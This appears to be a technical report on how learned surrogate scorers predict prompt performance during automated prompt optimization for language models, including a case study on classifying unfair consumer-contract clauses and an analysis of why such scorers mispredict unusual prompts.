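# Errors of learned surrogate scorers in prompt selection, and how to detect them

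## What a surrogate scorer replaces when prompts are selected

Prompt optimization is the automated search for an instruction (a prompt) that makes a large language model perform well on a given task. Small changes in a prompt's wording or layout can change how often the model answers correctly. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Sclar and colleagues in which subtle format changes moved accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points on some tasks. In the paper's own tests of 15 open models on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, the best and worst of 100 prompt templates differed by around 10 points within a subject for most models.

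Prompts can differ enough in performance to make comparing many of them worthwhile. Comparison is expensive because measuring a prompt's performance reliably requires running the language model with it on many examples. A surrogate scorer is a small model, trained on a few prompts with known results, that predicts a new prompt's score without those runs. A search that relies on one can consider far more prompts for the same money, but it can also select a poor prompt because the scorer overrated it. The harm from a wrong prediction depends on which part of the search the scorer takes over.

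### Proposing, scoring and keeping

*A Survey of Automatic Prompt Optimization with Instruction-focused Heuristic-based Search Algorithm* (2025) treats prompt design as a search problem in which an algorithm repeatedly evaluates candidate prompts and adapts them based on the results. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) divides this cycle into evaluation, pruning (dropping the weaker prompts) and expansion (generating variants of the rest).

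The procedure in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) is a simple instance. It starts by running a basic prompt on a set of training examples. A language model then receives the prompt and the examples that were answered incorrectly, and writes revised versions. The procedure scores each revision on a separate validation set and carries the most accurate one into the next round, for up to three rounds. A third set, the test set, is used only at the end, to measure the selected prompt on examples the search did not use.

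The measuring step in this cycle is direct scoring, which means running the language model with a candidate prompt on labelled items (examples with a known correct answer) and recording how well it does. If the task has right and wrong answers, the prompt's score is the share of items answered correctly. A search compares its candidates on a set of items called the score set, which many papers call the validation set.

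Scoring prompts directly takes one run of the language model for each prompt on each item. *Explore More, Validate Less* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) compares two optimizers, one that takes 6,000 runs to score 20 prompts on 300 items and one that takes 9,000 to score 30. A pool of 100 candidates would take 30,000. Writing a candidate takes far fewer runs than scoring it. *Efficient Prompt Optimisation for Legal Text Classification with Proxy Prompt Evaluator* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2025) counts 222 calls per candidate in an ordinary search, 200 of them for scoring. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports that an optimizer that revises prompts by reflecting on its own failures also spends most of its runs on validation scores, which serve only to choose between candidates. By the time it reached its best prompt, it had used between 79 and 737 runs to learn how to revise prompts, while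 its total budgets ranged from 1,839 to 7,051 runs.

*Query-Dependent Prompt Evaluation and Optimization with Offline Inverse RL* (Sun, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2023) estimates that testing one prompt on 10,000 arithmetic questions with GPT-3.5-turbo costs about one dollar. At that rate, a search through thousands of prompts would cost thousands of dollars. *Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lists waiting time and providers' usage limits as further burdens of testing prompts, and points out that tasks such as improving a piece of writing may need human judges for every answer.

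Building candidate prompts can take longer than scoring them. Zhou and Cheng built pools of 100 candidates but scored only 20 of them in full, and building, which included some runs on training questions, took longer than scoring in seven of their ten combinations of model and benchmark. At the same speed, scoring all 100 would have taken longer than building them in nine of the ten. A surrogate scorer therefore saves the most time when a search would otherwise score nearly every candidate it proposes, and less when the search already does little scoring.

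### Two ways to predict a score

A small predictive model cannot work on raw text, so nearly all surrogate scorers start from embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a pre-trained language encoder computes from a text, and texts with similar content tend to get similar lists. Lee and colleagues used encoders that turn each text into 384 or 768 numbers. A scorer predicts similar results for prompts with similar embeddings, so two paraphrases of one instruction will usually get similar predictions.

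Training adjusts the scorer's parameters until its predictions match recorded results. A model can match those records closely and still fail on new ones, so developers set aside some records as validation data and check the predictions against them. Each record pairs one prompt with one item, so developers can run different tests by setting aside new items, new prompts, or both.

One kind of scorer is a classifier that predicts whether the language model would answer a given item correctly under a given prompt. Averaging its predictions over all items gives the prompt's score. In 2023, Sun and colleagues trained such a classifier on existing results from benchmarking other researchers' prompts on public arithmetic datasets. They used embeddings of the prompt and the question as inputs to boosted decision trees, which worked better for them than a neural network.

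The other form is a regressor, which predicts a single number for each prompt without predicting results on individual items. Schneider, Wistuba and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperband-based Bayesian Optimization for Black-box Prompt Selection*, predict a prompt's error rate on the validation set with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. They embed the prompt's instruction and worked examples separately, and a small neural network condenses the two embeddings into ten numbers that the Gaussian process takes as input.

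Scoring 20 prompts on 300 items yields 6,000 training records for a classifier and only 20 for a regressor, but both learn from the same 20 prompts. The classifier's additional records provide a lot of information about which items are hard without adding any new prompts, which are what a search has to choose between.

### PromptEval

Lee and colleagues based their scorer on PromptEval, a method from Maia Polo and colleagues. Sun and colleagues had a correctness classifier earlier, but later work on surrogate scoring took its statistical model and name from PromptEval. Maia Polo and colleagues originally designed PromptEval for a different purpose, to measure how a language model performs across a large range of prompts so that a leaderboard need not depend on one arbitrary template. Filling in the complete table of results, with one row per prompt and one column per item, would take far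 too much computation. They assumed that only a small fraction of the cells, say under 5%, would contain a real result, and set out to estimate the rest.

The model comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed to analyse examinations. There, a student's chance of answering a question depends on the student's ability and the question's difficulty. PromptEval puts the prompt in the student's place:

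P(correct) = sigmoid( f(prompt) − g(item) ), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here f(prompt) is the prompt's strength and g(item) is the item's difficulty. A prompt of strength 1 has a 73% chance of success on an item of difficulty 0, 50% at difficulty 1, and 27% at difficulty 2. Fitting the model means choosing f and g to make the observed successes and failures as probable as possible. In the versions that Maia Polo and colleagues tested, this amounts to logistic regression and takes a few seconds on a laptop.

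Because of the subtraction, the formula gives a stronger prompt a better chance than a weaker one on every item. It can't represent a prompt that helps on long questions and hurts on short ones, although Sun and colleagues built their method on the observation that no prompt is best for all questions. This assumption about how prompts work may do little harm to an average over a fixed set of items, but it may not hold in the data.

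There are also several ways to compute f. The simplest, the Rasch model, gives each prompt its own free parameter, which only results for that prompt can determine. The other versions compute a prompt's strength from features of its text: an embedding reduced to 25 numbers, an embedding from an encoder fine-tuned on evaluation data, or simple counts of things like line breaks and colons. Unlike the Rasch model, these versions can compute a strength for any text, including a prompt that no one has run.

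PromptEval then estimates the score of a prompt by keeping the real results and filling the gaps with predictions:

estimated score = (correct answers observed + sum of predicted probabilities for the remaining items) / number of items

Suppose the score set has 100 items, and the language model has answered 8 of them with one prompt, 6 correctly. The surrogate predicts an average chance of success of 0.70 on the other 92. The prompt's estimated accuracy is then (6 + 92 × 0.70) / 100, or 70.4%.

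The algorithm is designed to spread real evaluations evenly across prompts and items. At each step, it picks one of the prompts with the fewest evaluations, then picks one of the least-used items among those the prompt has not yet been run on, and runs that pair. The evaluation counts of any two prompts therefore never differ by more than one, and once the budget reaches the number of prompts, each prompt has at least one real result.

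Maia Polo and colleagues tested PromptEval with budgets of 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 evaluations on MMLU, BIG-bench Hard and LMentry. The baseline averaged the results available for each prompt. Every version of PromptEval estimated the spread of scores across prompts better than the baseline, and the versions with text features did best overall. Even with 200 evaluations, under 1% of the average MMLU table, the method estimated the median prompt's score accurately.

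This result is strong for its purpose, but it only partly applies to choosing a prompt. The error measure sorts the true scores and the estimates separately, then compares the two sorted lists, so an estimator could do well on it while assigning the right scores to the wrong prompts. The extremes of the distribution were also harder to estimate than the middle and needed more evaluations, and a search chooses its prompt from the top extreme. The accompanying proof assumes that the logistic formula is correct when it shows that the estimates converge to the true values as the number of prompts and items grows.

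In a separate experiment on selection, Maia Polo and colleagues combined their estimates with a procedure that eliminates weak prompts in rounds and runs more real evaluations as it goes. The prompts it chose performed closer to the true best than those chosen by a competing method from Shi and colleagues. This is good evidence that PromptEval helps select prompts from a fixed pool when new measurements are collected throughout.

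### Candidates with no results of their own

An optimizer adds new prompts to its pool as it runs, often by revising the ones that scored best. Maia Polo and colleagues left extending PromptEval to such an evolving set for future work. If a scorer replaces direct scoring in that setting, nobody has run the new prompt, so there are no observed correct answers to count. The formula above loses its first term, and the estimate is only an average of predictions.

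A scorer inside a search learns from one group of prompts and predicts scores for another, which the search produces later as it moves steadily away from where it began. The MMLU and LMentry estimates also rested on few real evaluations. At the lowest budget, roughly 99% of each MMLU estimate was prediction, and on LMentry, with at least 226 templates per task, 200 evaluations could not cover every prompt. But nearly all the prompts being assessed had contributed to the fit, so the model was describing a population it had sampled evenly.

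A few real runs can also catch failures that are hard to predict from a prompt's text. Agrawal and colleagues ran their optimizer in reverse to search for harmless-looking additions that damage performance. Adding remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to an ordinary instruction cut GPT-5 Mini's success rate on a set of competition mathematics problems from 76% to 10%. The model mostly printed the placeholder from the formatting rule instead of its answer. Ten direct runs would almost certainly expose such a prompt. Agrawal and colleagues did not test whether a surrogate scorer would detect the problem, and one trained without examples of similar failures would have little basis for predicting it.

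### Filling in, screening, choosing

A surrogate scorer can do three jobs in prompt selection, each riskier than the last. It can fill in missing results, as in PromptEval. It can select which candidates to score directly, as in the searches by Schneider and colleagues and by Zhou and Cheng, and in *Grammar-Guided Evolutionary Search for Discrete Prompt Optimisation* (2025). Or it can make the final choice, where the prompt with the highest predicted score is chosen without being scored directly.

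Suppose prompt A would answer 70% of items correctly and prompt B would answer 75%, but the scorer predicts 85% for A and 76% for B. If the language model has already answered 80 of 100 items under each prompt, at those true rates, and the predictions fill in the other 20, A scores 73% and B scores 75.2%, so the better prompt is still selected. If the scorer is used only for screening, A takes up a place on the shortlist, but direct scoring then ranks it below B. Direct scoring can't correct the opposite error, where the scorer rates a good prompt too low to make the shortlist, because that prompt is never run. If the final choice is based on the scorer's predictions, the user gets A, the worse prompt, with an accuracy estimate that is 15 points too high.

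None of these studies tested one scorer in all three jobs, so the ordering is inferred from this reasoning rather than measured. It also depends on how many results the scorer fills in, because picking the top estimate from a nearly empty table is close to choosing by the scorer alone. With 40 real results per prompt instead of 80, A would come out at 79% and B at 75.6%, and the wrong prompt would rank first.

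Sun and colleagues let their scorer choose the prompt because they wanted a different one for each incoming question, when the right answer is unknown and direct scoring is impossible. Lee and colleagues had labelled items and could have scored prompts directly, but used a learned scorer to save model calls. Their scorer picked the final prompt and also supplied the scores that guided the search, so a wrong prediction could affect which prompts the optimizer revised next.

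## A scorer trained on thirty prompts for legal classification

Lee and colleagues tested their scorer on a task from consumer law. Terms of service often contain clauses that are unfair to the customer, such as ones that let the company end the contract without giving a reason. In this task, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta released in 2024, reads one clause at a time and labels it fair or unfair. Lee and colleagues searched for the prompt that made its labels most accurate.

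The clauses come from CLAUDETTE, a collection of real contracts annotated by legal experts. The original version, described in *CLAUDETTE* (2018), had 50 contracts and over 12,000 sentences. *Memory networks for consumer protection* (Ruggeri, Lagioia and colleagues, 2020) expanded it to 100 contracts and 21,063 sentences, 11.1% of which contained a potentially or clearly unfair clause. Lee and colleagues report 50 contracts but 20,417 clauses, so they probably used the larger version. Because unfair clauses are rare, a model that labels every clause fair is right about 89% of the time.

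### The search and its training data

The search follows *PromptAgent* (2023), which applies Monte Carlo tree search to prompts. Each node of the tree is a version of the prompt, and each branch is a revision. The search moves down the tree towards prompts that have led to high scores, writes revisions of the prompt it reaches, scores them, and uses those scores to decide where to go next. To write a revision, the language model labels 20 clauses with the current prompt. It then writes a criticism of its mistakes in one further call and uses that criticism to rewrite the prompt in another. Each expansion of the tree produces four revisions, and an ordinary search scores each one by running it on 200 clauses.

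Lee and colleagues wanted to replace those 200 runs with predictions. They first ran an ordinary search with direct scoring and took 30 prompts from different depths of its tree, so that the sample included simple early prompts and more complex later ones. They then ran Llama with each prompt on 500 clauses, half fair and half unfair, which took 15,000 calls. For each call, they recorded an embedding of the prompt, an embedding of the clause, the clause's correct label, and whether Llama had answered correctly.

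Lee and colleagues tried two encoders and two predictive models. Sentence-BERT is a general-purpose encoder, while LEGAL-BERT was built for legal text, and they trained it further on the fairness labels. The predictive models were logistic regression, as in PromptEval, and a neural network with three hidden layers. They tested each combination on another 200 clauses, this time without balancing fair and unfair ones. Logistic regression predicted Llama's correctness with an accuracy of 0.85 using Sentence-BERT embeddings and 0.93 using LEGAL-BERT's. The neural network reached 0.93 with Sentence-BERT and 0.91 with LEGAL-BERT. They kept the two combinations that reached 0.93.

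That figure shows how well the scorers handle new clauses, but it may not show how well they handle new prompts. Lee and colleagues describe the 200 clauses as unseen, but not the prompts. They say they built the validation set by the same procedure as the training set, which most naturally means with the same 30 prompts. If so, the scorers had already learned from 500 results for every prompt in the test, whereas during a search they have to score prompts for which they have no results.

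Even the clauses may not have been entirely new to the logistic scorer. Lee and colleagues trained its encoder, LEGAL-BERT, on the fairness labels of all training and validation clauses, so the 200 clauses were in the encoder's training data unless they came from the test set. The effect may be small, because those labels mark which clauses are unfair, not which ones Llama misclassifies.

### From predicted correctness to macro F1

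Since accuracy rewards a model for ignoring unfair clauses, Lee and colleagues scored prompts by macro F1. The F1 score of a class combines precision (the share of clauses given that label that deserve it) with recall (the share of clauses deserving the label that receive it):

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the two classes. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) explains that a high score requires high correctness on every class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

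If 890 of 1,000 clauses are fair and 110 are unfair, a model that calls everything fair has an accuracy of 0.89, an F1 of 0.94 on fair clauses and an F1 of 0 on unfair ones. Its macro F1 is 0.47. Another model finds 55 of the unfair clauses and wrongly flags 45 fair ones. Its accuracy is only slightly higher, at 0.90, but its F1 on unfair clauses is 0.52 and its macro F1 is 0.73.

Macro F1 requires the labels that Llama would give, but the scorer predicts only whether Llama would be correct. Because there are only two classes, the search can infer Llama's label from that prediction. It records the clause's true label if the scorer predicts a correct answer and the opposite label if the scorer predicts an error, then computes macro F1 from these labels. Because this requires no calls to Llama, Lee and colleagues could use the whole validation set of 8,279 clauses instead of the usual 200.

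This rule discards the scorer's uncertainty. Suppose the scorer gives each of 100 fair clauses a 60% chance of a correct answer. With the usual cut-off of 50%, the search records 100 correct answers, although the scorer's probabilities imply about 40 errors. PromptEval would instead add up the probabilities and count 60 correct answers.

The logistic scorer also shares PromptEval's assumption that a stronger prompt has a better chance of getting each item right, which is a poor fit for macro F1. Wording that makes Llama flag more clauses as unfair will catch more of the unfair ones but also mislabel more of the fair ones, and macro F1 depends heavily on that trade-off. The logistic scorer can't represent the trade-off, because whenever it predicts that a prompt will do better on unfair clauses, it also predicts that the prompt will do better on fair ones.

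For the same reason, the larger score set adds little to this scorer's ranking. If the scorer rates one prompt as stronger than another, it predicts that the first will succeed on every clause where the second does, and perhaps on more, so the first can never receive a lower macro F1, whichever clauses are in the score set. Going from 200 clauses to 8,279 can break ties but can't reverse the order of any two prompts. The neural network can combine prompt and clause features in more complicated ways, so neither restriction applies to it.

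### What the selected prompts achieved

Lee and colleagues ran the search with each scorer and with three other ways of scoring: direct macro F1, direct accuracy, and random numbers. They then ran Llama with each search's final prompt on the test set of 3,784 clauses. The last column below is this report's rough calculation from the two published scores, assuming that 11% of the test clauses are unfair.

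| Scores that guided the search | Test accuracy | Test macro F1 | Unfair clauses found (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.81 | 0.67 | about 70% |
| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.69 | about 35% |
| Direct accuracy | 0.87 | 0.72 | about 60% |
| Neural network | 0.90 | 0.73 | about 50% |
| Direct macro F1 | 0.89 | 0.74 | about 60% |

The random search is the baseline for judging a scorer. Llama's macro F1 was 0.53 with an untuned prompt and 0.67 after the random search, which ignored quality. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from revising prompts in response to errors. Good scoring added at most another 0.07. The neural network gained 0.06 over the random search and logistic regression gained 0.02, even though both had the same validation accuracy.

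Accuracy doesn't show this difference, because both scorers led to prompts with an accuracy of 0.90, barely above what a model would get by always answering "fair". According to the calculated column, the prompt selected with logistic regression missed about two thirds of the unfair clauses, which the classifier is supposed to find. The random search's prompt found more of them but also raised many false alarms.

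Some of these gaps are too small to interpret. *Confidence interval for micro-averaged F1 and macro-averaged F1 scores* (Takahashi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2021) derives a formula for the uncertainty in macro F1 due to a limited number of test items. For a result like the neural network's, on 3,784 clauses, the formula gives a standard error of about 0.012. The gaps of 0.01 between the neural network and direct macro F1 and 0.02 between logistic regression and random numbers are well within that noise. The gap of 0.06 between the neural network and random numbers is much harder to explain by the choice of test clauses.

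Searches also vary from run to run, and Lee and colleagues report one result per method with no measure of spread. For comparison, *ESPO* (2026) repeated two other prompt optimizers with three random seeds on seven benchmarks and found average standard deviations of 1.16 and 1.81 percentage points in accuracy. *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification* (2026) also used three seeds and found variation under 2% in most settings. Those experiments used different models and tasks, and a search guided by a scorer could vary more. If the variation was similar here, a second run could easily reverse the order of methods that differ by 0.01 or 0.02. The neural network's 0.04 advantage over logistic regression is more suggestive, but it is still weak evidence because each method was run only once.

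The direct search's scores were also noisy. If its 200 clauses contained the natural share of unfair ones, only about 22 were unfair, and the same formula gives each prompt's macro F1 a standard error of about 0.05. Direct scoring could therefore do better than the 0.74 it reached here. The neural network made prediction errors but used 41 times as many clauses, and Lee and colleagues suggest that the larger set made its scores more stable. They did not run a direct search on the larger set or a surrogate search on the smaller one, so the effects of the scorer and the score set can't be separated.

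Lee and colleagues also compared their method with two existing optimizers. OPRO, which asks a language model for new prompts based on earlier ones and their scores, reached a macro F1 of 0.46. GrIPS, which edits phrases within a prompt, reached 0.22. Both scored below the untuned prompt, which reached 0.53. Neither result is much evidence about surrogate scoring because, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, Llama received less legal context in the OPRO and GrIPS tests. Conventional classifiers trained on the full training set beat every prompt. A support vector machine using word frequencies reached 0.78, and LEGAL-BERT reached 0.85.

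### When the training data pay for themselves

The case for the scorer rests on the calls it saves as well as on quality. In an ordinary search, each expansion makes four revisions at 222 calls each, for a total of 888. The surrogate search skips the 200 scoring calls per revision, which reduces the total to 88.

Each expansion therefore saves 800 calls, so the savings exceed the 15,000 calls used for training data after 19 expansions. The searches averaged 35 expansions per run. At that length, an ordinary search makes 31,080 calls, while a surrogate search makes 18,080 including the training data, or 42% fewer. A later search on the same task can reuse the scorer and makes only 3,080. The savings are larger if direct scoring has to cover all 8,279 clauses, because a single expansion would then take 33,204 calls.

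The break-even point leaves out some of the calls used in preparation. The training prompts came from an ordinary search, which would have needed at least eight expansions, or 7,104 calls, to produce 30 prompts. Checking the scorer took another 6,000 calls if the validation set paired 200 clauses with 30 prompts. Counting both moves the break-even point to 36 expansions, about the length of one average run. A developer who already has suitable prompts from an earlier search needs fewer of these extra calls, and one who plans several searches can spread them across those searches. A developer running a single search from scratch might save no calls.

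Lee and colleagues also report that running time fell by a factor of three. They caution against generalising from this figure, because they accessed Llama through an online service but ran the scorer on their own machine.

### The warning and the missing measurement

The main risk, which Lee and colleagues acknowledge, is that the scorer may fail on prompts unlike those it learned from, because thirty prompts are few compared with the number a search could produce. If the scorer greatly overestimates one of these unfamiliar prompts and there is no direct scoring, the search is likely to select that prompt. They add that the scorers are black boxes, which makes biases hard to notice during the search.

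Lee and colleagues did not measure how often this happens, and no one else can work it out from their published results. Calculating the size of an overestimate means subtracting the real score from the predicted one. For the two selected prompts, they give the real macro F1 on the test set, 0.69 and 0.73, but not the macro F1 that the scorers predicted. The test result would be the same whether the logistic scorer had predicted 0.70 for its final prompt and been almost right, or 0.90 and been badly wrong.

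A good final result doesn't rule out overestimation either. The neural network's score for the selected prompt may have been far too high, but the selection could still be good if the scores for the alternatives were too high by about as much. The logistic scorer's weaker result could come from one badly overrated prompt or from an inability to tell good prompts from mediocre ones. Distinguishing these explanations would require direct scores for a range of the candidates each search considered, including some it rejected.

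The errors may also differ with another language model. Lee and colleagues note that their scorer is tied to Llama's particular mistakes, and that a model as small as Llama depends heavily on the exact wording of the legal context it receives. *Text to Trust* (Juttu, Singireddy and colleagues, 2025) tested five OpenAI models with one fixed prompt on a smaller version of the CLAUDETTE data. The best of them, o3-mini, labelled 86% of clauses correctly, compared with 64% for Llama with its untuned prompt. The comparison is loose because the prompts and test clauses differed, but a scorer trained on Llama's results would probably predict many errors that o3-mini does not make.

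### One long prompt and one short one

The two scorers selected very different prompts. The one chosen with logistic regression is a single 110-word question about whether the clause sets out both parties' rights, gives adequate notice, avoids broad penalties, explains the consequences of the user's actions, provides a fair way to resolve disputes, and deals with intellectual property and liability. It mentions changes to the contract three times, and one of its conditions is garbled, requiring the clause to be "not reasonably favoring the service provider". The one chosen with the neural network is a 19-word question about whether the clause might impose unilateral changes or liabilities, or compromise personal information, in a way that favours one party.

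Read literally, the long prompt sets a standard that almost no single clause could meet, since a clause about refunds has no reason to mention intellectual property. A model that applied it strictly would call nearly everything unfair. Llama evidently did not, because an accuracy of 0.90 is impossible with that many false alarms. By the calculation above, it flagged too few unfair clauses. The prompt's effect on Llama is hard to guess from its text, which was the only information the scorer had.

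Two examples can't establish that the logistic scorer overrated a prompt because it was long and looked thorough. The scorers differed in encoder and predictive model, and each guided its own search, so they did not choose from the same candidates. Lee and colleagues observed that prompts tend to grow longer deeper in the tree, so length partly reflects where a search stopped. They also drew training prompts from several depths, so the logistic scorer may have learned from prompts of similar length.

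## Why unusual prompts receive wrong predictions

Lee and colleagues trained the scorers on 15,000 records that contain only 30 different prompts, with 500 results for each. Those results show how well each prompt works, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points, but not how well a different wording would work. The scorers therefore had only 30 examples from which to learn the effect of wording.

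Even 30 may be too high, because the prompts came from one search tree and many of them probably share sentences. Two nearly identical prompts with similar results provide little more information than one.

The same 15,000 calls could have covered 300 prompts with 50 clauses each. Suppose half the prompts include a definition of unfairness, accuracy is around 80%, and other differences between prompts shift accuracy with a standard deviation of 5 points. With 30 prompts and 500 clauses each, the estimated benefit of the definition has a standard error of about 1.9 points. With 300 prompts and 50 clauses each, the standard error falls to about 0.9 points, even though each prompt's accuracy is less certain. Writing the additional 270 prompts at 22 calls each would take about 6,000 more calls.

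### More dimensions than prompts

An embedding has 384 or 768 numbers, far more than the number of training prompts. The embeddings of thirty training prompts can differ from one another in at most 29 independent directions, just as three points always lie in a plane. That leaves at least 355 independent directions in which the training prompts are all alike if the embedding has 384 dimensions, and at least 739 if it has 768.

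The records can't show how Llama's answers change when a prompt moves in a direction in which the training prompts don't vary. Logistic regression is usually trained with a penalty on large weights, which gives such directions a weight of zero. For example, if every training prompt asks for a one-word answer, the records contain nothing about the effect of asking for an explanation first. The prediction for a prompt that asks for one will depend mainly on its other features.

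Maia Polo and colleagues reduced their embeddings to 25 numbers, which makes the fit more stable. But thirty prompts are still few for estimating 25 weights, and any information lost in the reduction can no longer affect the prediction.

### How logistic regression extrapolates

The logistic scorer joins the embedding of the prompt to the embedding of the clause and gives each number a weight:

P(correct) = sigmoid( a·e(p) + b·e(x) + c )

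Here e(p) and e(x) are the embeddings of the prompt and the clause, a and b are lists of weights, and c is a constant. The term a·e(p) is the sum of the numbers in the prompt's embedding, each multiplied by its weight, so the prompt contributes the same number for every clause. The scorer gives its highest rating to the prompt whose embedding lies furthest in the direction of a, and it estimates that direction from 30 examples.

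Suppose the clause and the constant together contribute 1.5 for a typical clause, and the training prompts contribute between −1 and 1. The logit, which is the sum that goes into the sigmoid, then lies between 0.5 and 2.5, so the predicted chance of a correct answer ranges from 0.62 to 0.92. If the search then proposes an unusual prompt that contributes 3, its logit is 4.5 and its predicted chance is 0.99, higher than for any training prompt. No result supports that figure, because it comes from extending a straight line three times as far as the data go.

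The relationship between a prompt's features and its performance may change direction outside the range of the training data. For example, adding legal detail might improve Llama's results until the prompt reaches about 60 words, then worsen them. If all the training prompts were shorter than 60 words, they would show only the improvement, and the scorer would rate a 300-word prompt highest. Collecting more results for the same short prompts would not correct this.

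Predictions far from the data would be unreliable even if the line were straight. In ordinary straight-line regression, the standard error of the fitted line at a point z is proportional to

√( 1/n + (z − m)² / S )

where n is the number of examples, m is their average position, and S is the sum of their squared distances from m. For 30 prompts spread evenly between −1 and 1, the error at 3 is about five times the error at 0. This calculation takes the direction a as known, so it leaves out the uncertainty in a itself. The scorer's output contains none of this information, and a prediction of 0.99 can easily pass for near certainty.

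Some encoders scale every embedding to a length of 1, which caps the prompt's contribution at |a|, the length of a. This cap can still be far above the contributions seen in training, because prompts for one task tend to have similar embeddings. If |a| is 10 and the training prompts contribute between −1 and 1, a new prompt can contribute 3, or even 10 if its embedding points exactly along a.

A prompt with an ordinary embedding can also have an unusual effect. A small change in formatting can greatly affect accuracy but hardly alter the embedding, so the scorer will make nearly the same prediction for both versions. Measuring the altered prompt's distance from the training prompts would not reveal this error.

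### Neural networks and Gaussian processes

Other scorers behave differently on prompts unlike their training data. *Budgeted Prompt-Set Expansion and Refinement for Language Models via Simulation Optimization* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) gives the formulas for several models that predict prompt scores, and each formula determines how its model behaves on such prompts.

A Gaussian process bases its prediction on how close the new prompt is to each training prompt. One common measure of closeness is

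k = exp( −d² / ℓ² )

where d is the distance between two embeddings and ℓ sets how quickly the influence of a known score fades. Take a single training prompt that scored 10 points above average, and ignore noise. A new prompt at distance ℓ has k = 0.37, so the model predicts a score 3.7 points above average. At twice that distance k is 0.02, and the prediction is only 0.2 points above average. The model's stated uncertainty meanwhile rises to its maximum. Far from all the data, it predicts an average score with wide error bars, where the logistic scorer in the example above predicted 0.99.

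This protection depends on the measure of closeness. With a linear measure, the Gaussian process becomes Bayesian linear regression, so its predictions again follow a straight line, although its stated uncertainty grows with distance. The distances can also be misleading if a neural network shortens the embeddings first, as in the method of Schneider and colleagues. A network trained on few prompts could place an unusual prompt next to ordinary ones, and the Gaussian process would then make a confident prediction for it.

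A neural network's predictions for unusual prompts depend on its activation function, the operation that each unit applies to its input. With the common ReLU function, a unit is on when its input is positive, and outputs that input. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero. As a prompt's embedding moves away from the training data in a straight line, each unit eventually stays on or stays off, and the network's output then changes at a constant rate. The output can rise or fall, depending on which units are on, and a final sigmoid will push the prediction towards 1 or 0. With the tanh function, the units level off and so does the output, but the training data do not determine the level. In either case the scorer's predictions can be far too high or far too low, and its errors can differ from clause to clause.

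### Predicting stronger models from weaker ones

The largest measurement of this kind of failure comes from a related problem, predicting a language model's benchmark score. Running a new model on a whole benchmark is expensive, so researchers run it on a few items and predict the full score using the complete results of earlier models. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods for doing this on 19 benchmarks, with complete results from at least 84 models on each.

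They divided the models into known and new ones in two ways. In one test, a random three quarters of the models were known, and the methods predicted the scores of the rest. In the other, the weakest half were known and the top 30% were new. In the main comparison, each method could use 50 real results from each new model. The table gives the average error in percentage points for five of the methods.

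| Method | New models similar to the known ones | New models stronger than the known ones |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of 50 random items | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on 50 random items | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 random sets of items | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Item response model | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Average adjusted by predictions | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The plain average uses no data from earlier models, so its error hardly changed. Regression on a carefully chosen set of items, the best method on similar models, was nearly three times worse than the plain average on stronger ones. The item response model, which belongs to the same family as PromptEval, lost its advantage but did not fail as badly. Only the last method, which starts from the average of the real results and uses predictions only to adjust it, still beat the plain average overall. It did better on 18 of the 19 benchmarks,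 though the improvement was small.

Testing each model on more items left most of the regression's error in place. When Zhang, Dorner and Hardt raised the number of real results per model from 50 to 200, the error of the plain average on stronger models fell from 4.6 to 2.0 points, while the error of regression on random items fell from 13.6 to 11.1. The additional results made the inputs more precise, but the regression was still fitted to weak models. Running the same 30 prompts on more clauses has a similar limitation.

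Errors also tended to be larger for new models that were less similar to the known ones. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt measured similarity by how much more often two models were right or wrong on the same items than would happen by chance given their accuracies. For regression on random items, the correlation between similarity and error was below −0.2 on 13 of the 19 benchmarks. This measure requires observed answers, so a surrogate scorer cannot calculate it for a prompt that has not been run. The scorer has to use similarity of text instead, and two prompts with similar texts may not produce similar mistakes.

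These experiments extrapolated to new models, not new prompts, so the size of the errors does not carry over. The gap between weak and strong models may be much wider than the gap between early and late prompts in a search. But the benchmark methods had an easier job in one way, because they started with 50 real results for every new model, while a scorer that replaces direct scoring has none for a new prompt. The reported errors are absolute differences, so they do not show whether the methods rated the stronger models too high or too low. Still, a prompt search, like a benchmark, is most useful for finding something better than what came before, and the known results are mostly from weaker examples.

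### Tests on new prompts

There is less direct evidence on prompts. Zhang, He and colleagues tested four Bayesian scorers: linear regression, a Gaussian process and two kinds of neural network, one of them a variational autoencoder. The prompts were for sorting words alphabetically with GPT-3.5-turbo and text-davinci-003, two OpenAI models that are now several generations old. The researchers represented each prompt as 50 numbers and trained the scorers on a random 70% of the prompts, with five noisy scores for each. The scorers then predicted scores for the remaining prompts, whose true scores were estimated from 50 runs each.

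All four scorers made large errors when the total was 50 prompts, which left 35 for training, slightly more than Lee and colleagues had. The scorers were also overconfident, as their 90% intervals contained the true score less than 90% of the time. Predictions improved as the total rose to 500 prompts. Linear regression improved least and the neural network did best, which suggests that the scores did not follow a straight line even among prompts of the same origin.

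This test was easier for the scorers than a search would be. Zhang, He and colleagues generated the prompts by making random changes to the embeddings of a few examples and turning the results back into text. They kept a new prompt only if its similarity to the one it came from fell within a set range. Because they split the prompts at random, the test prompts were new to the scorers but not unusual. Scorers trained on a few dozen prompts were unreliable even without extrapolating.

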